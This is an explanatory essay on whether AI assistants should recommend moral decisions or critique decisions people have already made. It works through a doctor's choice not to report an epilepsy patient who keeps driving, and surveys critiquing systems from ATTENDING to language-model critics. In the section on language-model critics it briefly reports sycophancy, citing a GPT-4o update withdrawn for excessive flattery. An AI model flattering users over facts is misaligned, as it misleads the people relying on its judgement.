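# Should AI Assistants Critique Human Moral Decisions or Recommend Them?

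## Two ways a machine can help with a moral decision

An AI assistant can help a person with a moral decision in two main ways. In recommendation mode, the system tells the person what to decide, usually before they have committed to a view. In critique mode, the person decides first, and the system then comments on faults, gaps or risks in that decision. Medical software of both kinds existed decades before today's AI chatbots.

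The choice between critiquing and recommending matters more now because people bring moral questions to general-purpose AI systems. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes people asking these systems about jobs, friendships and relationships, and letting them draft messages or screen job candidates. The IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, warns that outsourcing ethical decisions could eventually weaken people's capacity for ethical reflection. An assistant that recommends might save someone from a bad mistake, but it might also do thinking that the person should have done. An assistant that critiques leaves that thinking to the person, but its critique may come too late to change their mind.

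### The patient who still drives

A doctor in England has a patient with epilepsy whose last seizure was five months ago. He still drives to work, and he asks her not to tell the licensing authority. She thinks he will start hiding his seizures from her if she reports him, so she decides to stay silent.

British rules give patients with epilepsy little choice about driving. Under *Assessing fitness to drive* (2025), the guide for clinicians from the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), a car driver must notify the agency and stop driving for 12 months after the latest seizure. Exceptions include people who have established a pattern of seizures only during sleep over at least a year. Bus and lorry drivers must go ten years without seizures or epilepsy medication.

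The patient has the legal duty to notify the DVLA, while the doctor has a professional duty set by her regulator, the General Medical Council. Under the GMC's *Confidentiality* (2017, last updated December 2024), she should explain to the patient that he must notify the DVLA, warn him that she may have to do it herself, and note the advice in his record. If he keeps driving, she should make every reasonable effort to persuade him to stop. If that fails, she has to consider whether his driving exposes other people to a risk of death or serious harm. If she believes it does, she should contact the DVLA promptly, trying to tell him beforehand and writing to him afterwards.

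So her silence is hard to reconcile with the guidance unless she has judged the danger to others to be small. The GMC leaves that judgement to her and lists what to weigh: harm to the patient, including to his future treatment, harm to trust in the profession, harm to others if she keeps quiet, and whether a less intrusive step would be enough. It adds that professionals who apply the standards with judgement and in good faith will be able to "explain and justify" what they did.

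Suppose she had described the situation to a recommending assistant before making up her mind. It might have written:

> You should tell the DVLA. Your patient had a seizure five months ago and is still driving, which puts other people at risk of serious harm. Try once more to persuade him to stop and to notify the agency himself. If he refuses, tell him you are going to report him, then do it and confirm it to him in writing.

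A critiquing assistant would wait for her decision and her reason for it. It might then write:

> You have decided not to report him because you expect him to hide future seizures if you do. Your note does not record whether you told him that he is legally required to notify the DVLA, or that you may have to do so yourself. It covers the harm to his care but not the harm to other road users, and your regulator expects you to weigh both. Have you asked whether he would stop driving if he had another way to get to work?

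Both texts rest on the same guidance, and a doctor who took either seriously might make the same phone call, but they leave her different thinking to do. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as one of direction: a person given a finished solution has to reason backward from it, while a person still building one reasons forward.

They built an assistant of each kind and tested them with 21 participants, who had to assemble an investment portfolio for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old. RecommendAI suggested a set of funds to suit the current portfolio. ExtendAI required participants to write out what they planned to buy or sell and why, then returned that text with its own comments in bold. ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions. RecommendAI gave people more new ideas and took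 less mental effort to use. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. The sample is too small to establish which approach is better overall, but each had advantages the other lacked.

### What separates the modes

The two modes differ in who commits to a judgment first, whether the system states its own verdict, and whether it comments on every case or only when it finds a fault. These differences can also be used to classify some related designs.

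| Mode | Who commits first | Does the system state a verdict? | When does it comment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Usually the system | Yes | In every case |
| Critique | The person | Not necessarily, though the comments may imply one | When it finds a fault; some versions comment every time |
| Questioning | Nobody needs to | No | In every case |
| Arguments on both sides | Nobody, or the person picks an option to examine | No | In every case, or on request |
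| Silent monitoring | The person, by acting | No, only a warning | Only when it detects a problem |

The verdict column oversimplifies. The critic in the doctor's case never wrote "report him", but its comments all favored reporting, so she could easily guess its verdict. Some early critiquing programs even worked out a complete plan of their own before commenting on a doctor's.

A machine can also recommend a decision based on the user's values rather than its own. *AI as IA* (2025) describes an advisor, proposed by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, that starts from the user's stated values and works out what they imply, processing far more information than any human expert could. Nobody then has to choose one moral system for everybody, which matters because different cultures can judge the same action in opposite ways. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that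 the assistant may become an echo chamber for the user's moral views, and that it has no obvious way to respond if the principles it receives are unacceptable. If a doctor told such an advisor that confidentiality always comes first, it would presumably recommend that she stay silent.

A questioning assistant says less. It might ask the doctor only what she thinks the patient would do if she told him she had to report.

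An assistant that lists arguments gives the doctor more to consider. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes the best-known design of this kind, "evaluative AI". The person chooses a hypothesis, the system supplies evidence for and against it, and the person decides which hypothesis to look at next. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. The doctor would ask for the considerations for and against silence, then perhaps for those for and against reporting.

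Critique is different from playing devil's advocate. Reicherts and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which one version of the AI highlighted whatever counted against the user's preferred answer. A system like that objects to good decisions as readily as to bad ones, so users can't judge a decision from the mere fact that the system objects. If a critic comments only when it finds a fault, both its objections and its silence are informative, and a user may come to read silence as approval.

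Silent monitoring takes this furthest, because the person does not consult the system at all. Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, sketch a "Moral Observer" that watches for choices whose hidden consequences conflict with the user's values. Their example is someone about to start a washing machine while the power grid is under strain, so that the extra load may bring a coal plant into use. The system learns a score *Q*(*s*, *a*, *m*) for how well action *a* serves moral value *m* in situation *s*. It divides this by *Q*<sub>th</sub>(*s*, *a*, *m*), the score the action would have if it had always earned the best possible reward, and compares the result with a threshold ζ<sub>*m*</sub> between 0 and 1 that the user has set. An action is acceptable if

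*Q*(*s*, *a*, *m*) / *Q*<sub>th</sub>(*s*, *a*, *m*) ≥ ζ<sub>*m*</sub> for every value *m*,

and the situation counts as a dilemma if no available action passes. With thresholds of 0.8 for one value and 0.75 for another, an action that scores 8.5 and 8 out of a possible 10 passes on both. Raise the first threshold to 0.9 and it fails. The user has therefore made a good part of the moral judgement in advance, in choosing the numbers, and may not remember having done so when the warning comes or fails to come.

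One product can combine several of these roles. Tassella and colleagues add an "Organizer", which lays out a dilemma once the system has found it, and an "Expert". The Expert can propose options, pick the action that best fits preferences the user gave earlier, or show afterwards what a different choice would have led to.

### Decisions without an answer key

The doctor's decision is morally loaded, meaning that it affects other people's interests or rights, informed people disagree about it, and no later measurement can show who was right. Her patient's privacy and livelihood and the safety of strangers on the road are all at stake.

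The disagreement is public and ongoing. *Seizures, Driver Licensure, and Medical Reporting Update* (Tolchin, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of three American epilepsy and neurology organisations that the law should allow clinicians to report a dangerous driver but not require it, and should protect them from liability whether or not they report. The studies it reviews give the doctor's worry some support. They find that mandatory reporting does not reduce accidents, but is associated with more unlicensed driving and with more patients admitting that they withhold information from their clinicians. The paper also recommends a minimum of three seizure-free months before driving, which a medical board can extend in individual cases. Under that scheme her patient, at five months, might be driving lawfully, which he is not in Britain.

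American states have not agreed on an answer either. Tran and Lee (2024), in *Reporting Requirements, Confidentiality, and Legal Immunity for Physicians*, found that six states required physicians to report in November 2022, while the other 44 left the decision to them. In New Jersey, doctors had 24 hours to report and faced a $50 fine if they didn't. Tran and Lee also read the evidence less one-sidedly than the epilepsy organisations do, citing some studies that link physician reporting to fewer crashes. According to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A1652* (2026), a bill introduced in January 2026 would allow the state's doctors to report but no longer require them to.

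Britain may be moving the other way. When the current guidance was about to take effect, the chief executive of the GMC opposed a mandatory duty because it might damage patients' trust. In the UK government's *Road Safety Strategy* of January 2026, ministers promise to press regulators on the importance of notifying the DVLA when a patient will not or cannot do so. A government consultation on older drivers lists a legal duty to report unfit patients as one option.

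Later events would not settle who is right. If the patient drives for another year without a seizure, the doctor may have judged the risk well or been lucky, and either way it remains open whether she was entitled to expose other people to that risk. A crash would not show that she decided wrongly, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Better statistics would narrow the dispute, because part of it is about whether reporting prevents crashes at all, but people would still have to decide how much weight to give a patient's trust against a stranger's safety.

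Diagnosis is different, because the answer can often be checked later. If the doctor had asked whether a blackout was a seizure or a faint, further tests or the course of the illness would often show which it was. A researcher can then count how often people were wrong, and how often they were wrong because they followed the machine. Two experiments on the evaluative AI design also had a standard for scoring people's performance, though their results conflict. *From Evidence to Decision (2024)* reports that people who worked from evidence about hypotheses decided more accurately than people who received recommendations, and accepted fewer wrong outputs but rejected slightly more right ones. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework (2024)* reports that performance did not improve significantly and that participants made little use of the evidence offered.

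Much of the evidence about recommendation and critique comes from tasks with such a standard, and only part of it applies to the doctor's decision. Some of the questions she faces do have answers, such as when the last seizure was, what the GMC expects, and roughly how likely another seizure is. If people tend to miss an assistant's factual errors in diagnosis, they will probably miss them here too. Findings about behaviour, such as how strongly an early answer influences later judgement, may also apply when she weighs trust against safety, but that needs to be tested directly on moral decisions. A finding that one mode makes people more accurate has no clear meaning for that weighing.

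Researchers who study moral advice therefore need another standard, and Park and colleagues used each person's own values. They gave 121 participants a values questionnaire and showed each of them three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. The first advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option, for example that a devoted parent should take the promotion because the money will help the children. Participants wanted to consult the third advisor most often, in 40% of choices, so they seem to want something close to critique. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, and they measured whom people would ask, not whether the advice helped them.

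### Three tests

Comparing the two modes requires a standard that works without an answer key, and three tests can provide most of it.

The first is human oversight, meaning a person's actual ability to understand, question, change or stop a decision in which a machine takes part. The doctor formally has this in either mode, since she decides whether to pick up the phone. But after months of using the assistant, she may no longer be able or willing to disagree with it.

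Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. For a moral decision, "right" must be judged on points someone can check or argue about, such as whether the critic has described the GMC's guidance correctly, whether the risk it identifies is real, and whether its objection follows from the facts.

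Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to explain the decision and bear the consequences. For the doctor, this means explaining it in the patient's record and answering to her regulator and possibly a court. Most US states protect physicians who report, but Tran and Lee found only eight whose legal codes protect those who do not. If she wrote in the notes that the assistant had advised silence, that would explain where the decision came from, but she would still owe the injured driver a reason for it.

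## How a critiquing system works

The critiquing assistant needed the facts of the case and the decision the doctor had reached before it could comment on her silence. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, distinguishes a critiquing system, or critic, from an expert system by its use of the user's decision as an input. An expert system takes in only the problem and returns its own solution.

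MYCIN, an early expert system from Stanford, recommended antibiotics without considering what the physician planned to prescribe. The physician entered the findings on a patient's infection, and the program applied its rules to them. *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) reproduces one of these rules: if the organism stains Gram-positive, is round and grows in clumps, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is *Staphylococcus*.

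When a system recommends a plan, the physician has to accept or reject an answer she took no part in working out, and if she rejects it, the system has little more to offer. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, made this complaint about TraumAID, a University of Pennsylvania program that recommended plans for treating patients with penetrating injuries to the chest or abdomen. He proposed adding a critic, TraumaTIQ, that would start from what the physician intended to do.

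### From a plan to a comment

Gertner designed TraumaTIQ to interrupt surgeons the way a senior colleague might. Gertner imagines an inexperienced surgeon treating a patient who has been shot in the abdomen and is losing blood quickly. The surgeon decides on a CT scan to find the source of the bleeding before operating. A senior colleague interrupts to say that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information sooner, and that a chest X-ray would help rule out injuries higher up.

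The program first receives the patient's condition and the surgeon's orders. The surgeon can cancel an order before staff carry it out, so a comment at this stage can still change the treatment.

Next the system has to infer what the order is for, since an order for a CT scan doesn't state its purpose. TraumaTIQ combines general knowledge about which actions serve which goals with the details of the case, and updates this inference as new orders arrive. Other critics ask the user, as JANUS, a program for designing kitchens, did with a form about the user's goals. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, considers this step central to critiquing, because a physician who reviews a colleague's treatment also has to reconstruct what the colleague was trying to achieve. A critic that skips this step can comment only on features that matter to everybody. For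 example, it might advise putting the dishwasher to the right of the sink, which is poor advice for a left-handed cook.

The program then looks for faults. TraumaTIQ does this by comparing the surgeon's plan with the plan it rates best by its own standards. Few plans will match exactly, so it has to discard minor differences before commenting. In the general architecture that Irandoust describes, only differences beyond an acceptance threshold reach the part of the program that writes the text. Gertner wanted TraumaTIQ to leave out what the surgeon already knew, what any user would know, and trivial differences of preference. Whoever sets the threshold decides which faults deserve a person's attention. If the doctor's critic doesn't flag a missing line in the patient's record, a designer may have classed missing lines as minor.

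Finally, the system words its comment. A surgeon in an emergency has little attention to spare, so the comment has to be short, but it also has to explain enough for the surgeon to judge the objection.

All of this depends on what the program knows about the case. Irandoust reports a simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues in which human reviewers critiqued general practitioners' decisions from limited data on 87 visits. The reviewers made 90 requests for more information, and the practitioners supplied it for 64% of them. Afterwards the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged, altered the other 26% and added 15 new ones. So a critic can often say something useful from an incomplete record, but with more facts it would change the wording or judgment of about a quarter of its comments. Human reviewers are also probably better than software at guessing what a record leaves out. In the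 doctor's case, a missing fact could easily be decisive, such as that the patient stopped driving last week.

### The first critics

Perry Miller, an anaesthesia researcher at Yale, built the first prototype. In *ATTENDING* (1983), he objected that other medical programs in effect tried to tell physicians what to do. He thought clinicians might find a critique of their own plan more acceptable, and that it might avoid certain social, medical and legal drawbacks. He had not yet shown these advantages, and *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes them as potential. At the time, the program was used only experimentally, to teach anaesthesia residents.

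ATTENDING critiqued the anaesthetic plan for an operation. The physician picked the details of the patient, the procedure and the plan from menus. The program represented the options as a network of branching paths, with a complete plan as one route through it, from premedication to keeping the patient asleep. Each step had a list of possible risks. The program first assessed these roughly, could refine the assessment with rules about the particular context, and looked for other routes that might have fewer risks. It then passed the physician's route and any alternatives worth discussing to a module that assembled the critique in English prose.

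In an example from Rennels and Miller, a physician proposes to induce anaesthesia with thiopental in a patient who has severe asthma and possibly a low blood volume. ATTENDING's critique mentions two risks, a tightening of the airways and a fall in blood pressure, and names ketamine as an alternative that helps with both. The choice stays with the physician, though the critique clearly favours ketamine.

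Miller expected critiquing to be most useful in fields like anaesthesia, where competent practitioners do things differently and much depends on subjective judgement. But according to Irandoust, experience led him to conclude that it was important to choose a constrained domain, and he moved from anaesthesia to the narrower problem of treating high blood pressure. A critic is easier to build for problems with few right answers than for the open-ended ones where critiquing seems most attractive.

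ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on cancer chemotherapy, began by recommending treatments. Physicians complained about having to override its suggestions when they wanted to do something else, and in 1983 Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe described how they had turned it into a critic. Physicians now entered their own treatment plan first. Langlotz and Shortliffe wrote that a critique explains "the significant differences" between plans (quoted in Irandoust). Users could pick a term from a menu and trace the rules behind the program's criticism of that part of their treatment.

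The conversion removed a source of irritation, since physicians who agreed with the program, or differed from it only slightly, no longer had to overrule it. But ONCOCIN still needed its own treatment plan to compare with the physician's, even though it no longer presented that plan first.

### Comparing plans or checking for faults

ONCOCIN uses differential critiquing, in which the system works out its own solution, compares it with the user's and reports the differences. TraumaTIQ does the same, and Irandoust puts ATTENDING in this class because it used its own solution generator to evaluate each part of the physician's plan. In analytical critiquing, the system checks the user's solution against rules and known errors without producing its own, as a spelling checker does.

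When a problem has several good solutions, a differential critic may issue a warning just because the user's plan differs from its own, even though both would work. If the two plans differ fundamentally, it can report only that its own achieves good results, without explaining what is wrong with the user's. People who want the warnings to stop will tend to make their work more like the system's. Such imitation may be welcome in training, where the program usually knows more than the student. Irandoust warns that in other settings it can hamper creativity or promote overconfidence.

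An analytical critic leaves more room for unusual plans, because it steers people away from known problems instead of towards a known solution. It can also work with very little knowledge. HYDRA, another design program, had only 24 critiquing rules, and in one study its generic comments helped both amateur and expert kitchen designers. However, an analytical critic catches only the faults that somebody has written a rule for. For example, JANUS checks for undesirable arrangements of kitchen units, but a kitchen that passes every check may still be bad.

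Suppose a differential critic uses the GMC's guidance on patients who are unfit to drive. It works out a plan for the doctor that follows the guidance, ending with a report to the DVLA if the patient keeps driving and the danger to others is serious enough. Then it compares that plan with her plan, which is to stay silent, and lists every missing step. The most prominent is the report.

That criticism is fair if the doctor stays silent, but the critic might also object to a better plan. Suppose the patient has agreed to let a colleague drive him to work from today and to notify the DVLA himself by Friday, and the doctor will check that he has. This may well be a sound decision, because the GMC asks doctors to consider whether a less intrusive step would be enough. But if the critic's designers have simplified the guidance to "report any patient who has been driving against the rules", the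 critic will still object that the doctor has not called the DVLA.

The designers' choice of guidance matters just as much. A differential critic based on the American position that Tolchin and colleagues set out might raise no objection at five months.

An analytical critic would instead work through a list, checking whether the doctor has told the patient about his legal duty, warned him that she may have to report him, tried to persuade him to stop driving, recorded the advice, and weighed the danger to other people. It would object to each gap without working out whether she should call the DVLA. If she fills every gap and still decides not to report him, it has no further objection. If she writes that the danger is small, but believes this mainly because she has known the patient for years and likes him, the critic will not object unless a rule covers that kind of reasoning.

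The differential critic holds a recommendation that it does not state. The doctor could extract it by changing her plan one step at a time and watching which comments disappear. When none remain, her plan is close enough to the system's to fall within the threshold. The unstated recommendation is harder to challenge than an open one, because she sees separate objections and never the whole plan behind them. A designer could fix this by letting users see the system's plan once they have committed to their own. An analytical critic can also imply a recommendation, since only one option may satisfy all its rules, but the doctor or her regulator could read those rules.

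The user and the system may also have different priorities. VQ-ATTENDING, Miller's critic for ventilator settings, infers the goals of treatment before it discusses the settings. For one patient, it put getting enough oxygen into the blood first and avoiding oxygen poisoning second. Rennels and Miller ask what the program should do if the physician's goals differ from the program's, and suggest that it could critique the goals as well as the means. The epilepsy case needs a critique of goals because the doctor puts her patient's honesty with her first. A critic that puts road safety first will object to nearly everything she does until she or the system raises the disagreement about priorities.

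Some designs combine both procedures. Rhein-Desel and Puppe, whom Irandoust cites, paired a standard diagnostic program with a check against a library of obvious mistakes, so the user's answer had to meet a minimum standard regardless of the program's own diagnosis. Human experts seem to combine the two as well. Sumner and colleagues observed designers critiquing work both by checking it against criteria and by comparing it with other solutions.

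Miller held that a critic can look up a ready-made comment if designers can write a rule for each kind of wrong answer, the standards are few and objective, only one or two outcomes are correct, and each part of the plan can stand alone. The doctor's decision meets none of these conditions fully. For cases with many feasible solutions and mostly subjective standards, he proposed discussing the risks and benefits of the user's choice beside those of the alternatives, as ATTENDING did with thiopental and ketamine. A critic of this kind could list the risks of staying silent and the risks of reporting for the doctor. It would still need someone's view of how much a patient's trust is worth to conclude that one set of risks outweighs the other.

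### When to comment and how

A critic can wait until the user asks for it or monitor the work continuously. Waiting is less intrusive, but people tend to ask too late. Irandoust describes a study in which designers often called on a passive critic only when repairing the design had become too expensive. Critics that run continuously catch problems earlier, but they interrupt the user. Professional designers told Fischer and colleagues that such critics could break their concentration at the wrong moment, and an interrupted person may have to reconstruct what they were trying to do. JANUS commented as the user worked and also had a command for critiquing everything at once.

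For moral decisions, a further argument against waiting to be asked is that the people who most need a critique may not realise it. The doctor would consult a passive critic if she were uneasy about her silence, but she would have no reason to if she thought of it as ordinary medical confidentiality.

The timing of a critique also matters. A comment made immediately after a questionable choice reaches the user while the reasons are still fresh. A comment made at the end can take account of the whole plan, but by then other choices may depend on the bad one. Fischer and colleagues concluded, from their work on a program for laying out computer windows, that a critic should step in when a choice looks poor and later choices are likely to depend on it. In the epilepsy case, that moment comes before the patient leaves the room. If the doctor has promised him that she will not tell anyone, then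 acting on a critique that evening would mean breaking a promise as well as changing her mind. Some critics also offer guidance before the user makes a particular choice. How close this comes to recommendation mode depends on how much the guidance reveals.

Most critiquing systems only find fault, but some also praise. Fischer and colleagues argue that praise helps people keep the good parts of a design when they revise it. Vahidov and Elrod treat praise and criticism as settings a designer can adjust. More criticism pushes people to look for further alternatives, and more praise makes them readier to accept what they have. A system could therefore counteract a user's habits by criticizing more when the user settles too quickly and praising more when the user cannot settle at all. In a moral case, the trouble would come from how the user interprets the praise.

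 If the critic commends the doctor for protecting her patient's trust, she may take that as approval of her silence.

The last choice is whether to suggest a remedy. Some critics only point out the problem, while others also propose a solution. A critic for planning the operations of San Francisco's water department commented on the user's plan and then offered its own plans as alternatives. Its developers thought this suited subjective decisions with several valid approaches. A critic can also suggest a remedy without giving its preferred answer. For example, it could ask the doctor whether her patient would stop driving if he had another way to get to work. This gives her something to try, but leaves open what she should do if it fails.

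### Language models as critics

The designers of all these programs had to write down what counted as a good plan or a fault. A critiquing system that runs on a large language model may have no such list. Its designer writes a prompt, which might be an instruction as simple as "point out the weaknesses in this decision", and the model generates comments from patterns it learned in training. ExtendAI, the investment assistant that Reicherts and colleagues tested in 2025, uses a language model. So does AI Consult, a tool from the same year that reviews clinicians' decisions in Nairobi.

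This makes the early steps much easier. ATTENDING's users could enter only what its menus contained. The doctor can describe her patient in her own words, including details that no designer foresaw, and give her reason for staying silent, so the system has less to infer about her goal.

The model's way of finding faults is harder to classify. It might compare the doctor's decision with the answer it would have given, match it to familiar mistakes, or do both, and it has no separate module that would show which. It may therefore have a hidden recommendation that nobody designed. The doctor, or someone testing the system for her, can check for this by submitting the case twice, once with a decision to stay silent and once with a decision to report. If the model objects only to silence, it probably favours reporting. If it objects to both equally strongly, its objections don't show which decision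 is better.

The threshold for raising a problem is also set in words rather than as a number, and the model may apply an instruction like "mention only serious problems" differently from one run to the next. If the prompt demands weaknesses, the model can list some even for a good decision. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts or reasons support, has the opposite effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A critic with that fault might not question the doctor's silence simply because she sounded sure of herself.

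A model that writes fluently can make a weak objection persuasive. Park and colleagues' advisors used the same values to argue for opposite options, so an objection that appeals to what the doctor cares about may still be a bad one.

A designer can restore some of the older structure. The prompt can include the GMC's guidance and a list of required checks, and can instruct the model to quote the passage that supports each comment. Ordinary code can check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether 12 months have passed since the last seizure. The doctor could then verify the comments on procedure in a minute or two. A comment that she may be underrating the danger because she likes her patient would have no passage to support it, so she would have to judge it for herself. Such comments are a large part of the reason for using a language model.

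## What a critic can object to in a moral decision

When a critic objects that the doctor never recorded warning her patient, it can cite a rule requiring that record. If it objects that she is underrating the danger or is wrong to stay silent, it needs another standard of error, which someone has to choose. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) names ignorance, confusion and bias as common sources of mistaken moral judgement. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) sorts mistakes by how people could come to recognise them in themselves. A person may fail to do what they believe is right, misjudge what their values require in a particular case, or hold mistaken values.

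Most of what a critic might say to the doctor appeals to one of six standards, which differ in how much moral judgement the critic's designer has to supply.

### From wrong facts to wrong verdicts

A false belief about the world is the easiest thing for a critic to object to. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2020) points out that facts cannot fully prove a moral judgement but can refute one that rests on a false premise. If the doctor thinks her patient may drive again after six months, the critic can show her the DVLA's 12-month rule. Her main premise, that he will hide his seizures if she reports him, is harder to check. Studies link mandatory reporting to patients withholding information, but they concern patients in general, so the critic could fairly ask what she knows about this one. The critic would have less support for claiming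 that reporting prevents crashes, because reviewers of that evidence disagree.

A decision can also leave people or options out. O'Neill and colleagues imagine Flora, who is wondering whether to eat the chicken her grandmother has lovingly cooked. An assistant might remind her to consider her grandmother's feelings, because she has regretted ignoring the cook's feelings on similar occasions. The doctor's stated reason covers her patient and his care but not the people he might hit, and few would call it unfair to mention them. But the list of affected people has no natural end. The patient's family may depend on his wages, and the doctor's other patients with epilepsy may stop confiding in her if they hear that she reports people. A critic that mentions the road users but not the wages has already judged which effects matter.

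A critic can also object that her decision is inconsistent with an earlier one. Suppose that last year she reported another patient, a woman she had met once, who was also driving five months after a seizure. A critic with access to that case could ask how the two cases differ. Lara and Deckers want their assistant to press this kind of question. Someone who defends one action because it serves everyone's happiness, and demands another out of respect for a person whatever the effect on happiness, should have to say when each principle applies. They concede that a person who doesn't value consistency makes no logical error. The belief that consistency is good is itself a value judgement, though most people share it.

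The doctor might answer that the woman drove a school minibus and the man drives four miles on quiet roads. Reasonable people would disagree about whether that difference is enough. Even if it isn't, the critic can't tell which of the two decisions was the mistake. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors: A New Perspective from Moral Psychology*, doubt that inconsistency is a fault at all. People weigh the same considerations differently as time and context change, and in their view this flexibility is a necessary part of human moral thinking, which lets people respond to new situations. That seems right as a warning against treating every mismatch as an error, but it doesn't help a doctor who can't explain the mismatch, or whose only explanation is that she likes this patient better.

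A critic can also object that a decision conflicts with the person's stated values, rather than with her past conduct. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an assistant could check a tentative judgement against the user's deeper commitments. If the doctor once wrote that protecting life comes before everything else, her silence seems to conflict with that commitment. Iyer (2022), in *Moral Reflection with AI*, disputes this kind of inference. She describes someone who cares about the climate but drives to work because of family commitments and lack of time. An assistant might attribute the driving to bias, but Iyer finds it hard to call the choice biased or immoral. The person has several values, and not enough money to pay someone else to look after the family. Stated values may also be a poor guide because, as *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* observes, people's values often change and are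 often not explicit. An assistant can therefore be right that a decision conflicts with what the user told it without showing which of the two she should revise.

Breach of a professional rule is easy to detect, but it is not a neutral standard. A designer who treats the breach as a *moral* fault has to assume that the rule deserves obedience. The doctor could reply that she knows what the GMC expects and thinks it is mistaken here. Her view would have some support, since physicians in most American states have no duty to report at all. Lara and Deckers propose a more cautious assistant, which would tell the user when she departs from common sense or the legal view so that she thinks harder about it, but would not count the departure as an error.

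Finally, the critic can say that the decision is wrong. To do so, the critic must take a position on how much risk to strangers is acceptable to preserve a patient's trust. Most designers of moral assistants have tried to avoid building in such a position, but one group built one in, and their program shows what that requires.

### A program that returns a number

METHAD advises on whether a proposed medical treatment should go ahead. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues based it on three of the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's influential medical ethics framework, which are to do good, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy. They left out the fourth, justice, because countries and philosophers disagree too much about how to distribute health care fairly.

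The user answers up to 20 questions, such as how likely the treatment is to lengthen the patient's life and whether the patient is able to decide. The answers enter a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections, known as a fuzzy cognitive map. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, others for the principles. At each step a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed it, multiplied by the weights of the connections, and an S-shaped function *f* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

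*a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*))

Here *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the value of node *j*, and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of the connection from node *i* to node *j*. The steps repeat until the values settle. An output near 0 means strong opposition to the treatment, and an output near 1 means strong support.

The moral judgement is in the weights, which Meier and colleagues obtained with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random guesses and repeatedly generates new ones from those that best match a set of given answers. The answers came from 69 cases, mostly from ethics textbooks. Where a textbook gave no solution, the team's own ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely have said. The researchers considered using court rulings instead but rejected the idea because what is legal and what is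 ethical sometimes differ.

Counting any output of 0.5 or more as approval, METHAD's outputs matched the ethicists' judgments on 75% of new cases and 92% of its training cases. These rates measure agreement rather than correctness, since ethical cases, as Meier and colleagues acknowledge, rarely have objectively correct solutions. The program did worst when competent patients refused treatment that would greatly benefit them, as when a Jehovah's Witness declines a blood transfusion. Its scores for treating such patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. The researchers reduced the gap by adding more training cases in which autonomy decides the matter. They could do this only because they already knew which answer they wanted, so METHAD can hardly serve as an independent check on the people who trained it.

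METHAD, which was not designed for the epilepsy case, considers only the individual patient. It has inputs for the patient's life expectancy, quality of life and wishes, but none for a cyclist he might hit. A doctor who used it for this case could not tell from the number she received that it left out the main consideration against her decision.

### Advice from the user's values, or questions about them

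*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an advisor that takes the weights from the user instead of choosing them itself. Its advice is conditional, in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu want such an advisor because people often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about animals may not have time in the supermarket to find out how the hens lived, and so buys the eggs with the nicest box. The advisor would gather the facts, apply the user's criteria without emotion or favouritism, and rank the options by how well they comply. If users have no worked-out moral theory, it could ask what they think is right in various circumstances and infer their rules from the answers.

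A cruel user would get cruel advice. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore add basic filters, chosen by a panel of moral experts, to stop the advisor from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day. A filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses. In the doctor's case, it is unclear whether a filter that protects life would apply to a small risk of a fatal crash.

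Another worry is that the advisor will sometimes recommend things that the user finds absurd. Their answer is that such advice still shows the user what his principle implies, which makes the advisor more like a critic than it first appears. If it tells a convinced utilitarian to give most of his income to charity, he could give a third of it, or conclude that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Similarly, if the doctor had told the advisor that confidentiality always comes first, and it recommended silence about a bus driver with weekly seizures, she would presumably drop the "always".

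Lara and Deckers think that when an assistant recommends decisions from values its users have entered, the users need only accept or reject the result, without understanding how it follows from those values. They may also become less willing to revise their values after a seemingly reliable machine has based a recommendation on them. With the Socratic assistant, the user instead always proposes a solution first, the system examines it in stages, and the user makes the final decision. The system checks the facts, asks what vague terms mean, looks for fallacies and contradictions, and sets out the main theoretical positions on the issue. It may also warn the user that she is in no state to decide because she is short of sleep or has not eaten. Once she has decided, it can advise her on how to carry out the decision.

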